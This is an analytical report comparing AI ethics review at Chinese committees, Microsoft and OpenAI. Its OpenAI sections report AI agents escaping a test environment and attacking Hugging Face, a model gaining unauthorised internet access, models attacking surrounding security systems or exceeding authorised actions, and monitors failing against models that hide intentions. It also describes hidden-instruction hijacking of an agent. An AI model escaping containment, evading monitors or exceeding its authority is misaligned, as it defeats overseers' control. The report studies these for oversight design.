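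The Measures, however, require review before development starts, when the developer can use some of the time to hire staff or arrange computing power. A two-month wait is also less of a burden at the start of a year-long project than after the product is finished. A chatbot that qualifies for the exemption needs only the committee's review, which has a 30-day limit.

The seven weeks are also a poor measure of how often any one company needs a review, because the lead on the index passes between companies, most of them outside China, and a developer may go many months between major models. We also can't tell how long reviews take from the legal limit, since some committees may finish in a week, while others may use extensions or ask for several rounds of revisions.

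If a developer improved a listed system every seven weeks and each improvement changed the risks substantially, it would have to apply again before the last review had finished. Much therefore depends on which updates count as small changes eligible for the simplified route. Follow-up is also slow, since the lead on the index can change three or four times in six months. A committee that relied on scheduled checks could miss several generations of competing systems and any new dangers they had revealed. The duty to report changes in risk partly makes up for this, but only if the developer notices them.

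### The pilot programme

In May 2026 MIIT launched a pilot programme to put the Measures into practice. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), it begins in provinces that contain national pilot zones for AI innovation. These provinces are to refine their own rules, guide organisations in setting up committees, explore how to build service centres and carry out reviews. A national network will monitor ethical risks and offer training. Since the provinces were still exploring how to build service centres, small companies may have had few to choose from when the Measures took effect.

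The pilot's tasks also include turning experience from reviews into technical standards. The six criteria need this feedback from individual cases to the standing rules. If several provinces find that the same test exposes unsafe plant software, a standard could require that test everywhere and leave the unusual cases to committees.

On 26 August, MIIT's vice minister, Xin Guobin, said that multiple cities were being organised to carry out reviews (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). This suggests the programme was still at an early stage. Xinhua's report on the launch does not give the number of committees, cases or refusals.

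The government should already have some of these numbers. Since December 2023, organisations have had to register each new ethics committee within 30 days, register every listed project that wins approval, and submit annual reports by 31 March. The rules call for committees to publish their procedures but not their decisions, and they don't require the government to release the annual reports. American biosafety committees now have to post their minutes. Without similar disclosure in China, outsiders can't tell whether a committee that approves everything has good applicants or low standards.

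### How independent the reviewers are

The internal committee depends for its existence, staff and budget on the organisation it reviews. The rules do not protect its members from removal, and a single outsider might satisfy the requirement for outside members. The committee learns about a project mainly from the applicant's file. During follow-up it can demand further documents, but the Measures give it no right to test the system.

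The 2023 rules provide some counterweight by making it an offence to obstruct a review or to obtain approval with false information. Committee members can also be punished for using fraud to help a project through or for neglecting their duties. A member who fears the employer may still stay quiet, because it is hard to prove that someone approved a project out of fear. The organisation normally investigates violations first, but a higher authority investigates if the suspect is the organisation itself or its head. Local or national authorities organise investigations of major cases, and the body that manages a publicly funded project organises investigations of violations in that project.

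Service centres have fewer ties to the developer, but they may want its business. The Measures let an organisation commission a centre but don't specify who sets the fee or whether the organisation can go to another centre after a refusal. American commercial review boards are in a similar position, since sponsors can choose between them. The 2023 rules call for applicants to describe earlier ethics reviews of a project, which would reveal some attempts to find a more favourable reviewer if committees and centres checked.

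The rule against a centre reviewing the same project twice is useful but narrow. It doesn't stop a centre from advising a company on its application and then reviewing that application. A province may also hire a centre to run an expert review of a company that regularly hires that centre for other projects.

The government's experts are the reviewers most independent of the developer, which neither appoints them nor runs the group. They must also declare any direct interest. They are much less independent of the government, which organises the review and lists promoting the AI industry among the purposes of the Measures. The experts must judge a committee's conclusion in light of China's need for technological development. When a state-owned enterprise applies to a national department, the state both owns the applicant and organises the review.

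This matters most for systems that influence public opinion. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the 2025 draft as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the committees' job as confirming that a technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. An expert group might stop a tool for mass manipulation, but it might also stop one that helps citizens criticise officials, because the terms "public order" and "social mobilisation" cover both. An expert who thinks the government is using these terms to suppress criticism has no independent body to turn to.

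### The case for the design

Chinese commentators mostly present the Measures as a step from principles to practice. Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, quotes Wei Yiming, an information industry expert, who calls them an important extension and refinement of China's science ethics system. *China's trial guideline on AI ethics contribution to world*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that ethics should protect innovation, not obstruct it. Neither article offers evidence on how reviews have gone.

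周, 孙 and 周 (2024) praise the 2023 rules more specifically in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, an article in a Chinese journal of medical ethics. They credit the rules with making clear which organisations are responsible, introducing the list of risky activities, and pioneering expert review for the projects on it. This describes the design's main strength well, since local committees handle the many ordinary projects and the government reserves its experts for a few kinds of system, much as NIH keeps a small number of experiments for its own approval.

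The Chinese rules also cover developers that a condition on grants would miss. A company that trains a model with its own money has the same duties as a university with a state grant, and both must apply for ethics review before they start. Smaller companies can use service centres instead of assembling seven specialists of their own. Geopolitechs considers this mix of control and support the most distinctive feature of the Measures, because it makes ethics review a service that companies can buy.

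The protection this gives depends on enforcement. The Measures set no fines of their own and instead refer to the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. A company that skips review but breaks no rule on data or network security may face a mild or severe penalty, depending on how officials interpret those laws. Developers would learn far more about that risk from the first published cases than from the text of the Measures.

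## Microsoft's review of sensitive AI uses

Microsoft's review of its AI products focuses mainly on how people will use them. Its rules, the Responsible AI Standard, apply to every AI system it develops, and employees must report any system whose foreseeable use or misuse meets one of three triggers. A specialist team then reviews the case and can set requirements for the product team. Microsoft can also refuse a project. The reviewers are Microsoft employees, and senior executives decide the hardest cases.

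Microsoft's focus on use makes sense because it puts the same models into many products. A model that summarises meetings safely may be dangerous when it helps to run a prison, and testing the model alone would not reveal that. Microsoft has a separate policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, for dangerous abilities in its most advanced models.

### One standard and three triggers

Microsoft introduced the Standard internally in 2019 and published a second version in June 2022. It credits that version to a working group of more than 30 people, including researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers.

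Microsoft (2022) required each team to write an impact assessment describing how its system might affect people, organisations and society. Reviewers had to approve the assessment before development started. The team had to update it at least once a year, whenever it added an intended use, and before each new stage of release. Missing a target for human oversight did not automatically delay a system, because the team could agree a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap until it was closed. In sensitive cases, the team also had to consult the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the programme.

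The Office reviews a case if the system could do any of the following.

| Trigger | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|
| Have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities | Software that decides who gets healthcare first |
| Cause significant physical or psychological injury | Safety alerts in a factory |
| Restrict or undermine human rights | Cameras with image recognition in public places, which could discourage protest |

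The Office also keeps and periodically updates a list of "restricted uses". Microsoft reports in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that these uses are subject to specific limits, typically on development or deployment. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, restricted uses are not allowed.

All three triggers require judgement, since people can disagree about which injuries are "significant". They also depend on someone reporting the case, and a salesperson who reports a customer's project may delay or lose a sale. To reduce the risk that cases go unreported, Microsoft trains staff and requires teams to check their systems against the triggers every year. For generative AI, employees now answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to determine which requirements apply. Employees have less room for wishful thinking when they answer these questions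 than when they judge whether their own product is dangerous.

### A police request for facial recognition

One of the few decisions Microsoft has described in detail concerned a law enforcement agency's request for facial recognition. According to *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated Microsoft training page, the agency wanted to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

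An employee reported all three uses through a central online tool. The tool passes reports to a "Responsible AI Champ", a staff member who helps colleagues follow the rules. The Champ gathers the facts and checks whether guidance from past cases already answers the question. In this case the Champ worked with the Office of Responsible AI, the account teams and the customer, and they sent all three to a working group of Aether, an internal advisory committee on AI.

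The working group decided against supporting the traffic stops because it considered the technology too immature to prevent serious harm when it made mistakes. Roadside cameras work in uncontrolled conditions, and a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. Microsoft also cites studies in which AI misidentified women and members of minorities more often. Microsoft explained the problem to the agency, which dropped the idea.

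Microsoft agreed to help build a trial version for the two prison uses, on several conditions. People had to keep appropriate control over the system, and the agency had to train the staff who would use it. The agency and Microsoft also had to exchange feedback, and the agency had to come back to Microsoft before deploying the system for anything else.

Reviewing each use separately let Microsoft refuse one without refusing all three. But it explained the refusal more fully than the approval. A prison has better lighting and a known list of faces, but prisoners can't easily decline to take part, and a wrong match could still have serious consequences for them. The training page lists safeguards for the prison uses but doesn't explain why they were enough.

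Cases that the working group could not settle could go to the full Aether committee, which advised Microsoft's senior leadership team. The senior leaders made the final decision on novel, high-impact cases. By 2025 Microsoft described a somewhat different arrangement, in which a Sensitive Uses team handles the cases and a panel of other Microsoft staff helps with complex ones. A Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the programme. It is unclear whether the council also settles disputes about individual products.

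### What the reviewers ask for

According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, reviews end in requirements that often go beyond the Standard. Microsoft gives several examples in that report and in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

| Product | A risk found in review | A safeguard adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Impression, which drafts summaries of radiology reports | The draft contradicts the radiologist's findings | The feature is off by default, and no draft enters a patient's record until a radiologist approves it |
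| Copilot Voice, a spoken chatbot | It imitates a real person's voice | A filter blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer |
| Copilot Cowork, which sends emails and arranges meetings | Hidden instructions in outside material take control of it | The user must approve actions that send or change content, unless the original request already permitted them |
| Copilot Health, which answers medical questions | It answers without knowing an important fact | It asks follow-up questions, for example about the length and severity of symptoms |

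Most of these safeguards keep a person in charge or narrow what the product can do. They are more concrete than many of the promises made to Stanford's ethics panel, partly because Microsoft can build them into the software. The exception for Cowork may matter a good deal because a busy user can give broad permission at the start and then stop checking.

Microsoft also releases products in stages as a safeguard. It offered Cowork to early-access participants in March 2026 and to customers generally in June. It released Copilot Health first to selected American adults in May 2026, after more than 250 clinicians had helped evaluate it. Staged release limits how many people a mistake can affect, but only if someone is willing to stop the next stage.

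### How a decision on synthetic voices spread

Custom Neural Voice is a Microsoft service that creates a synthetic voice almost identical to a real speaker's. The insurer Progressive used it to speak to online customers in the voice of Flo, a character from its advertisements. A fraudster could use the same technology to impersonate someone's relative or employer.

After a Sensitive Uses review, Microsoft restricted who could buy the service and published a list of acceptable uses. It also added technical checks to make sure the speaker actively takes part in creating the voice. An advertising agency with an actor in its studio can therefore use the service, but someone with only old recordings of the actor should not be able to.

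In June 2022 Microsoft (2022) announced that it would apply similar controls to facial recognition, drawing on its experience with Custom Neural Voice. It limited the service to its partners and to "managed" customers, who work directly with a Microsoft account team. Both groups could use it only for purposes defined in advance, and existing customers got a transition period. Microsoft's experience with one product thus led it to tighten access to another, whereas NIH had used its experience with individual experiments to exempt whole classes of work from review.

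Microsoft later had a general policy called Limited Access, which also covered Azure OpenAI, the service through which its cloud customers use OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, customers had to register and declare that their use was an approved one. They could change the content filters and abuse monitoring only for approved uses, and only managed customers had the most freedom to change them.

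Access rules like these save reviewers from examining every customer, but a customer can make a false declaration, and a small company with a harmless project may not have an account team to vouch for it. The rules also work only while Microsoft runs the service. Microsoft has publicly released the parameters of Fara-7B, a small model that operates a computer, and it can't withdraw access from someone who has already downloaded them.

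Individual cases also shape the Standard. The Sensitive Uses team looks for recurring problems and writes early guidance for engineers, which Microsoft can later turn into formal policy. In 2024 the team drafted guidance on audio, image editing and AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard, which now has core requirements for all AI technologies and extra ones for particular situations, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version. Microsoft can now add a requirement for one situation without rewriting the rest, which should make it easier to turn case decisions into rules.

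### More than 450 cases a year

The Sensitive Uses team has received more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them arrived between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly double the roughly 240 a year that these totals imply for the earlier period. Microsoft also carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the same 12 months.

More than 30% of the 450 cases involved agents or other autonomous software. Nearly 30% were systems that Microsoft was building for particular customers. About 21% of those customer systems (fewer than 30 cases) were for healthcare and life sciences, and 10% (about 13 cases) were for financial services. Generative AI accounted for 77% of cases in 2024. In 2023 it accounted for nearly 70%, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

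Under the hypothetical cost model at the start, more than 130 cases involving AI agents in one year would justify a written rule, even if most of them still needed full review.

Alongside these figures, Microsoft does not say how many of the 450 cases it approved, placed conditions on or refused. We know it sometimes refuses because the training page describes projects that teams were advised to abandon. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* also reports the company's claim that it has declined to build and deploy specific applications.

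The case studies partly make up for the missing numbers because they describe risks and safeguards in some detail. But Microsoft chooses which cases to publish, and most of them end with a product going on sale. Customers can fairly expect confidentiality about projects they have not announced. Microsoft could still leave out their names and publish yearly totals for each outcome or short, anonymous reasons for its refusals.

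### What employees can and cannot offer

Because the reviewers work for Microsoft, they can join a project before its design is fixed. They can talk to the engineers, test unreleased versions and ask for changes while these are still easy to make. During the review of Copilot Voice, the Sensitive Uses team coordinated internal and external testers who attacked the product, then helped design the measurements that followed. A committee that met once a month to read documents would find it hard to do this.

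The reviewers see many products, so they can notice when two teams have the same problem. They can search past cases and adapt an existing answer, which is probably faster than writing a new one, although Microsoft publishes only how many cases it reviews, not how long the reviews take. Team members have backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, law, social science and international relations, and the panel adds experts in human rights and privacy.

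Microsoft's reviewers have much less independence than access. The company appoints and pays them, can move them to other jobs, and earns money from the products they approve. Unlike university biosafety committees, the team and its panel seem to have no outside members, since Microsoft's description mentions only its own staff. Scott, who helps lead the council, is also the company's executive vice president of AI, so he has the authority to stop a product but also a reason to want it released.

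Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, and its responsible AI leaders regularly brief a board committee. These measures may help an employee who thinks a manager has ignored a serious risk. They give little protection to people outside the company, such as a prisoner whom the software misidentifies, because the Standard is an internal policy that Microsoft can change or make exceptions to.

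Outsiders also can't build on the decisions as they could on published ones. A Champ can look up how Microsoft treated an earlier police request, but another developer can't, and neither can a legislator who wants to know which uses have proved too risky. Hardly anyone outside the company can read the reasons for its decisions. Microsoft may well have recorded them, so Justice Frankfurter's complaint about decisions with no general reasons does not quite apply.

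### Outside tests and withdrawn features

Outsiders have found problems that Microsoft's own testing missed. In March 2020 an academic study reported that speech recognition across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak. It then brought in a sociolinguist, collected more data and wrote the method into the Standard's fairness requirements. Researchers also found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

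Microsoft also commissions tests. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tried to make the image generator Microsoft Designer illustrate false political stories, and 12% of the 275 images contained problematic content. Microsoft improved the safeguards, reran the prompts that had produced this content, and reported that the rate fell to 3.6%. Microsoft ran the second test itself, on prompts it already knew, so the improvement may be smaller for new prompts.

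In early 2025 an independent body certified Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office software, under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The body had checked how Microsoft manages the product's risks. Microsoft also commissioned assessments of AI's effects on human rights in 2018 and 2024. None of this work tests whether the Sensitive Uses team decides individual cases well. An outside reviewer could test this by judging a random sample of closed cases, including refusals, without knowing what the team decided.

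The most useful evidence would be a product that passed review and later proved too risky. The nearest public example is Azure Face, Microsoft's facial analysis service. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features meant to infer people's emotions, and others that estimated characteristics such as gender and age. It noted that experts disagree about how to define emotions, that facial expressions may not mean the same thing everywhere, and that the technology threatens privacy. It also decided to carefully examine every AI system meant to detect emotions, whether or not the system analyses faces.

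Microsoft did not say whether the emotion features had ever gone through Sensitive Uses review. If they had, the reviewers either missed the objections the first time or later changed their minds. Otherwise, the triggers or the reporting failed to catch a product already on sale. Each failure needs a different remedy, and Microsoft could show outsiders which one occurred by publishing the product's review history.

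## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its review bodies

OpenAI reviews its most advanced models under its Preparedness Framework. The review starts from what a model can do, whereas Microsoft's review of sensitive cases starts from how people will use a product. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the evidence and makes a recommendation, but it can't stop a project. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release even if the framework would allow it.

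The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The second version was still the published one when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

### Three dangers and two thresholds

The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if people could not already do the same harm without frontier AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds.

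| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
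| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must protect any model at the High level against theft. In the first two areas, it also needs strong safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own harmful actions before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Version 2 doesn't specify any safeguards for that level, and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

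These thresholds describe the danger more directly than training compute does, but they are much harder to apply because experts may disagree about whether a model's help is "meaningful" or a target is "reasonably hardened".

OpenAI also studies abilities it cannot yet measure well enough to track, including long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. It removed persuasion from the framework in version 2 because it thought the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it now deals with political manipulation through its usage rules. Under China's rules, by contrast, systems that can steer public opinion go to expert review.

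### From test results to a recommendation

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents that greatly extend what AI can do, even if only employees will use them. It also covers major changes to how an existing model is released, such as publishing its parameters. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers doubtful cases. A smaller model made from one below the High level normally needs no extra safety measures.

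OpenAI first runs automated tests on each covered model. Reaching a preset score suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the advisory group, which considers the scores but isn't bound by them. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial or tests by outsiders.

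If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. For a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, OpenAI might argue that users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitors would catch anyone who did, and that only vetted researchers can use a less restricted version. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards the group has already examined.

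The group must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered version 2 clearly better than the first but objected that it does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. One reviewer might accept a 1% chance of failure and another a 10% chance, and both could defend their decision from the text.

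OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and find that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. This is partly reasonable, because OpenAI's refusals protect few people if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But two dangerous models may be worse than one, especially if they have different weaknesses. OpenAI also decides whether the extra risk is meaningful, even though it wants to release the second model.

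### Who can say no

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. The framework explicitly lets the leadership decide without the group, so that the group can't block a decision by delaying its advice. The members see internal reports that an outside committee normally wouldn't, but they have almost no independence from the company in appointment, pay or removal. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which gives them some chance to notice if the leadership has ignored the recommendation.

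The Safety and Security Committee has more authority. OpenAI (2025) says the committee was created in May 2024 and oversees major releases. OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board in September 2024, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

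A year later OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) contains these terms on safety:

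- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend all the company's board meetings.
- Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the interests of investors, when they decide questions of safety and security.
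- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

Delaware's statement of no objection also recognises the committee's power to stop a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring. Few other companies have promised a state government that they will preserve an internal review committee's powers.

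The committee's power to halt is clearest for releases. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", which should include training, but the sentence about halting mentions only the release of models or systems. A right to approve safety decisions might also cover whether to restart a training run. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or said how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how far the committee's authority extends.

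There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. He said its requests for more data had, in practice, delayed a model at other times. But he did not name the models in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, so it is hard to judge whether the delays addressed serious dangers.

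The committee's independence is also incomplete. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to name a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring but had not yet done so. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Part-time directors who depend on the company's employees for information can reject what they are asked to approve, but they may not learn about problems that nobody reports.

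### The first High cyber classification

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Altman announced on X that upcoming updates to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, would reach that level (The Decoder, *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*). He said OpenAI would start with restrictions to keep people from using the models for crime. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February with a system card, which is a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The company described the classification as a precaution.

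Within days a watchdog group claimed that the release had broken California's new AI safety law, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework is ambiguous about what a High cyber classification requires. It calls for strong safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. But the accompanying description of the danger refers to cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so a developer could argue that a model without that autonomy doesn't need those safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group could settle the meaning for OpenAI, but outsiders would benefit only if OpenAI published the interpretation.

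### The August pause and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but its own test results led OpenAI to announce on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra.

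OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and gave both developments as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold and that many Astra projects had to wait for more secure environments. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed until they met the new requirements, however long that took.

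On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on which part of the framework one reads. The table of thresholds requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused some work and continued smaller projects under stricter controls. The main text requires only that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and *Path to Astra* follows this reading. OpenAI can also argue it had new requirements in place before it restarted the large run, and the framework doesn't say it must publish them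 first.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had expected to write safeguards into the framework before any model became Critical, but was instead improvising them when it needed them. This is a strong objection even if OpenAI broke no rule. Standing rules are useful partly because people write them before they know which project the rules will delay. By August OpenAI had finished test results, a large run waiting and a product to release. The new safeguards may be good, but OpenAI chose them knowing how each would affect the run and the release.

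OpenAI published much more about the tests than about who made the decisions. *Path to Astra* does not say what the advisory group recommended or whether the board committee approved the restart. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee was overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

### Astra's restricted release

The framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and OpenAI concluded that Astra's did. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. Most users got a version that refused advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities. OpenAI planned to extend this access later to more people working on defence, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

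These restrictions correspond to the three kinds of argument in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests, monitored its use and limited who could have the strongest version. In tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring and access controls have to stop the other 8.5%.

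OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but it does not show that Astra never would. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

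OpenAI has warned that these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through another company's software stops.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet despite OpenAI's network controls. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI announced the pause within a week and said in November how long it had lasted.

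No capability threshold required this pause. The nearest rule in the framework is that OpenAI will review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working as expected. It doesn't require OpenAI to stop work during the review, so OpenAI did more than its published rules required. Future leaders could keep training under the same rules.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is the clearest case in which OpenAI stopped a release because of the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. It's not publicly known whether the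 advisory group recommended holding the model back, Altman decided it alone or the board committee insisted on it.

### Safety cases for training

On 29 September, in the paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed reviewing safety during training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed applying them before deployment, with developers explaining why a system is safe enough to develop.

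The Preparedness Framework already contained much of the method, because a Safeguards Report links each safety claim to evidence. It also let OpenAI review a model partway through development if forecasts suggested a severe risk. The new proposal would make such arguments a regular part of reinforcement learning, but does not cover the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines have three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

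| Claim | Evidence OpenAI's guidelines would provide | How the claim could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward harmful behaviour | Staff and AI agents have checked the training tasks, and the grading penalises cheating | Nobody noticed a flaw in one of the tasks |
| The model can't get out of its environment | Earlier versions from the same run have tried to break out, and engineers have closed the gaps | The next version is more capable than the one tested |
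| Staff would notice and stop an attempt | A live monitor pauses the run and alerts someone, and nobody can alter the records | The model has learned to hide its intentions |

The guidelines address the last problem by hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders. If graders penalised bad intentions in the reasoning, the model might learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further work.

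Reviewers can underestimate a danger if they treat the claims in a safety case as independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model tries to escape, a 1% chance that containment fails and a 10% chance that monitoring misses the attempt. Multiplying these invented figures gives one escape in 100,000 runs. But a model that tries to escape may be unusually good at finding gaps and avoiding monitors. If containment then fails 20% of the time and monitoring 50%, the chance is one in 1,000, a hundred times higher. Reviewers would need to ask for tests of all the layers together, using a model that is trying to defeat them.

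OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, since new abilities bring complications that are hard to predict. By November it described them as a process it had introduced. Models now have to pass a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from there to release. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee.

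This does not specify who must approve a case before a run continues. The word "may" is weaker than the framework's rule for deployments, which requires the advisory group to review every covered deployment. A run that continues for another month also stays in the research stage, so a review between stages would not catch a danger that appears halfway through. OpenAI says it also evaluates models during training, but a binding rule would have to specify the points at which a run stops unless the reviewers have approved the next part.

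Committees are too slow for the first response to an escape. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and IT之家 reports that a newer system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff can therefore stop an activity under a standing rule, and a committee can then decide whether it is safe to resume. Deciding whether to resume is usually harder, because the engineers believe they have fixed the problem and every day of waiting is expensive.

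### What release review missed

Supporters of the framework can argue that it is more than publicity, because OpenAI applied its thresholds even when they were inconvenient. It delayed Astra, restricted the model's most dangerous abilities and held back its successor. Help Net Security reports that the stricter controls caused significant costs and delays to research, and that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers.

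But the incidents happened during training and testing, before any release review could have prevented them. The framework required less at those stages. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's account, in which staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on 27 June and advised that it did not have to be stopped. They resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July after repairing a server. These decisions concerned a named project that could cause severe harm, but they did not involve a planned release, so nothing in the framework clearly required the advisory group to review them.

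OpenAI found in later tests that the safeguards then on its released products would have prevented the attack. If this is right, outside users were working with a better-controlled model than the company's own researchers were. The finding also suggests that the weakness lay in where OpenAI applied its safeguards, and that moving review into training is a sensible response.

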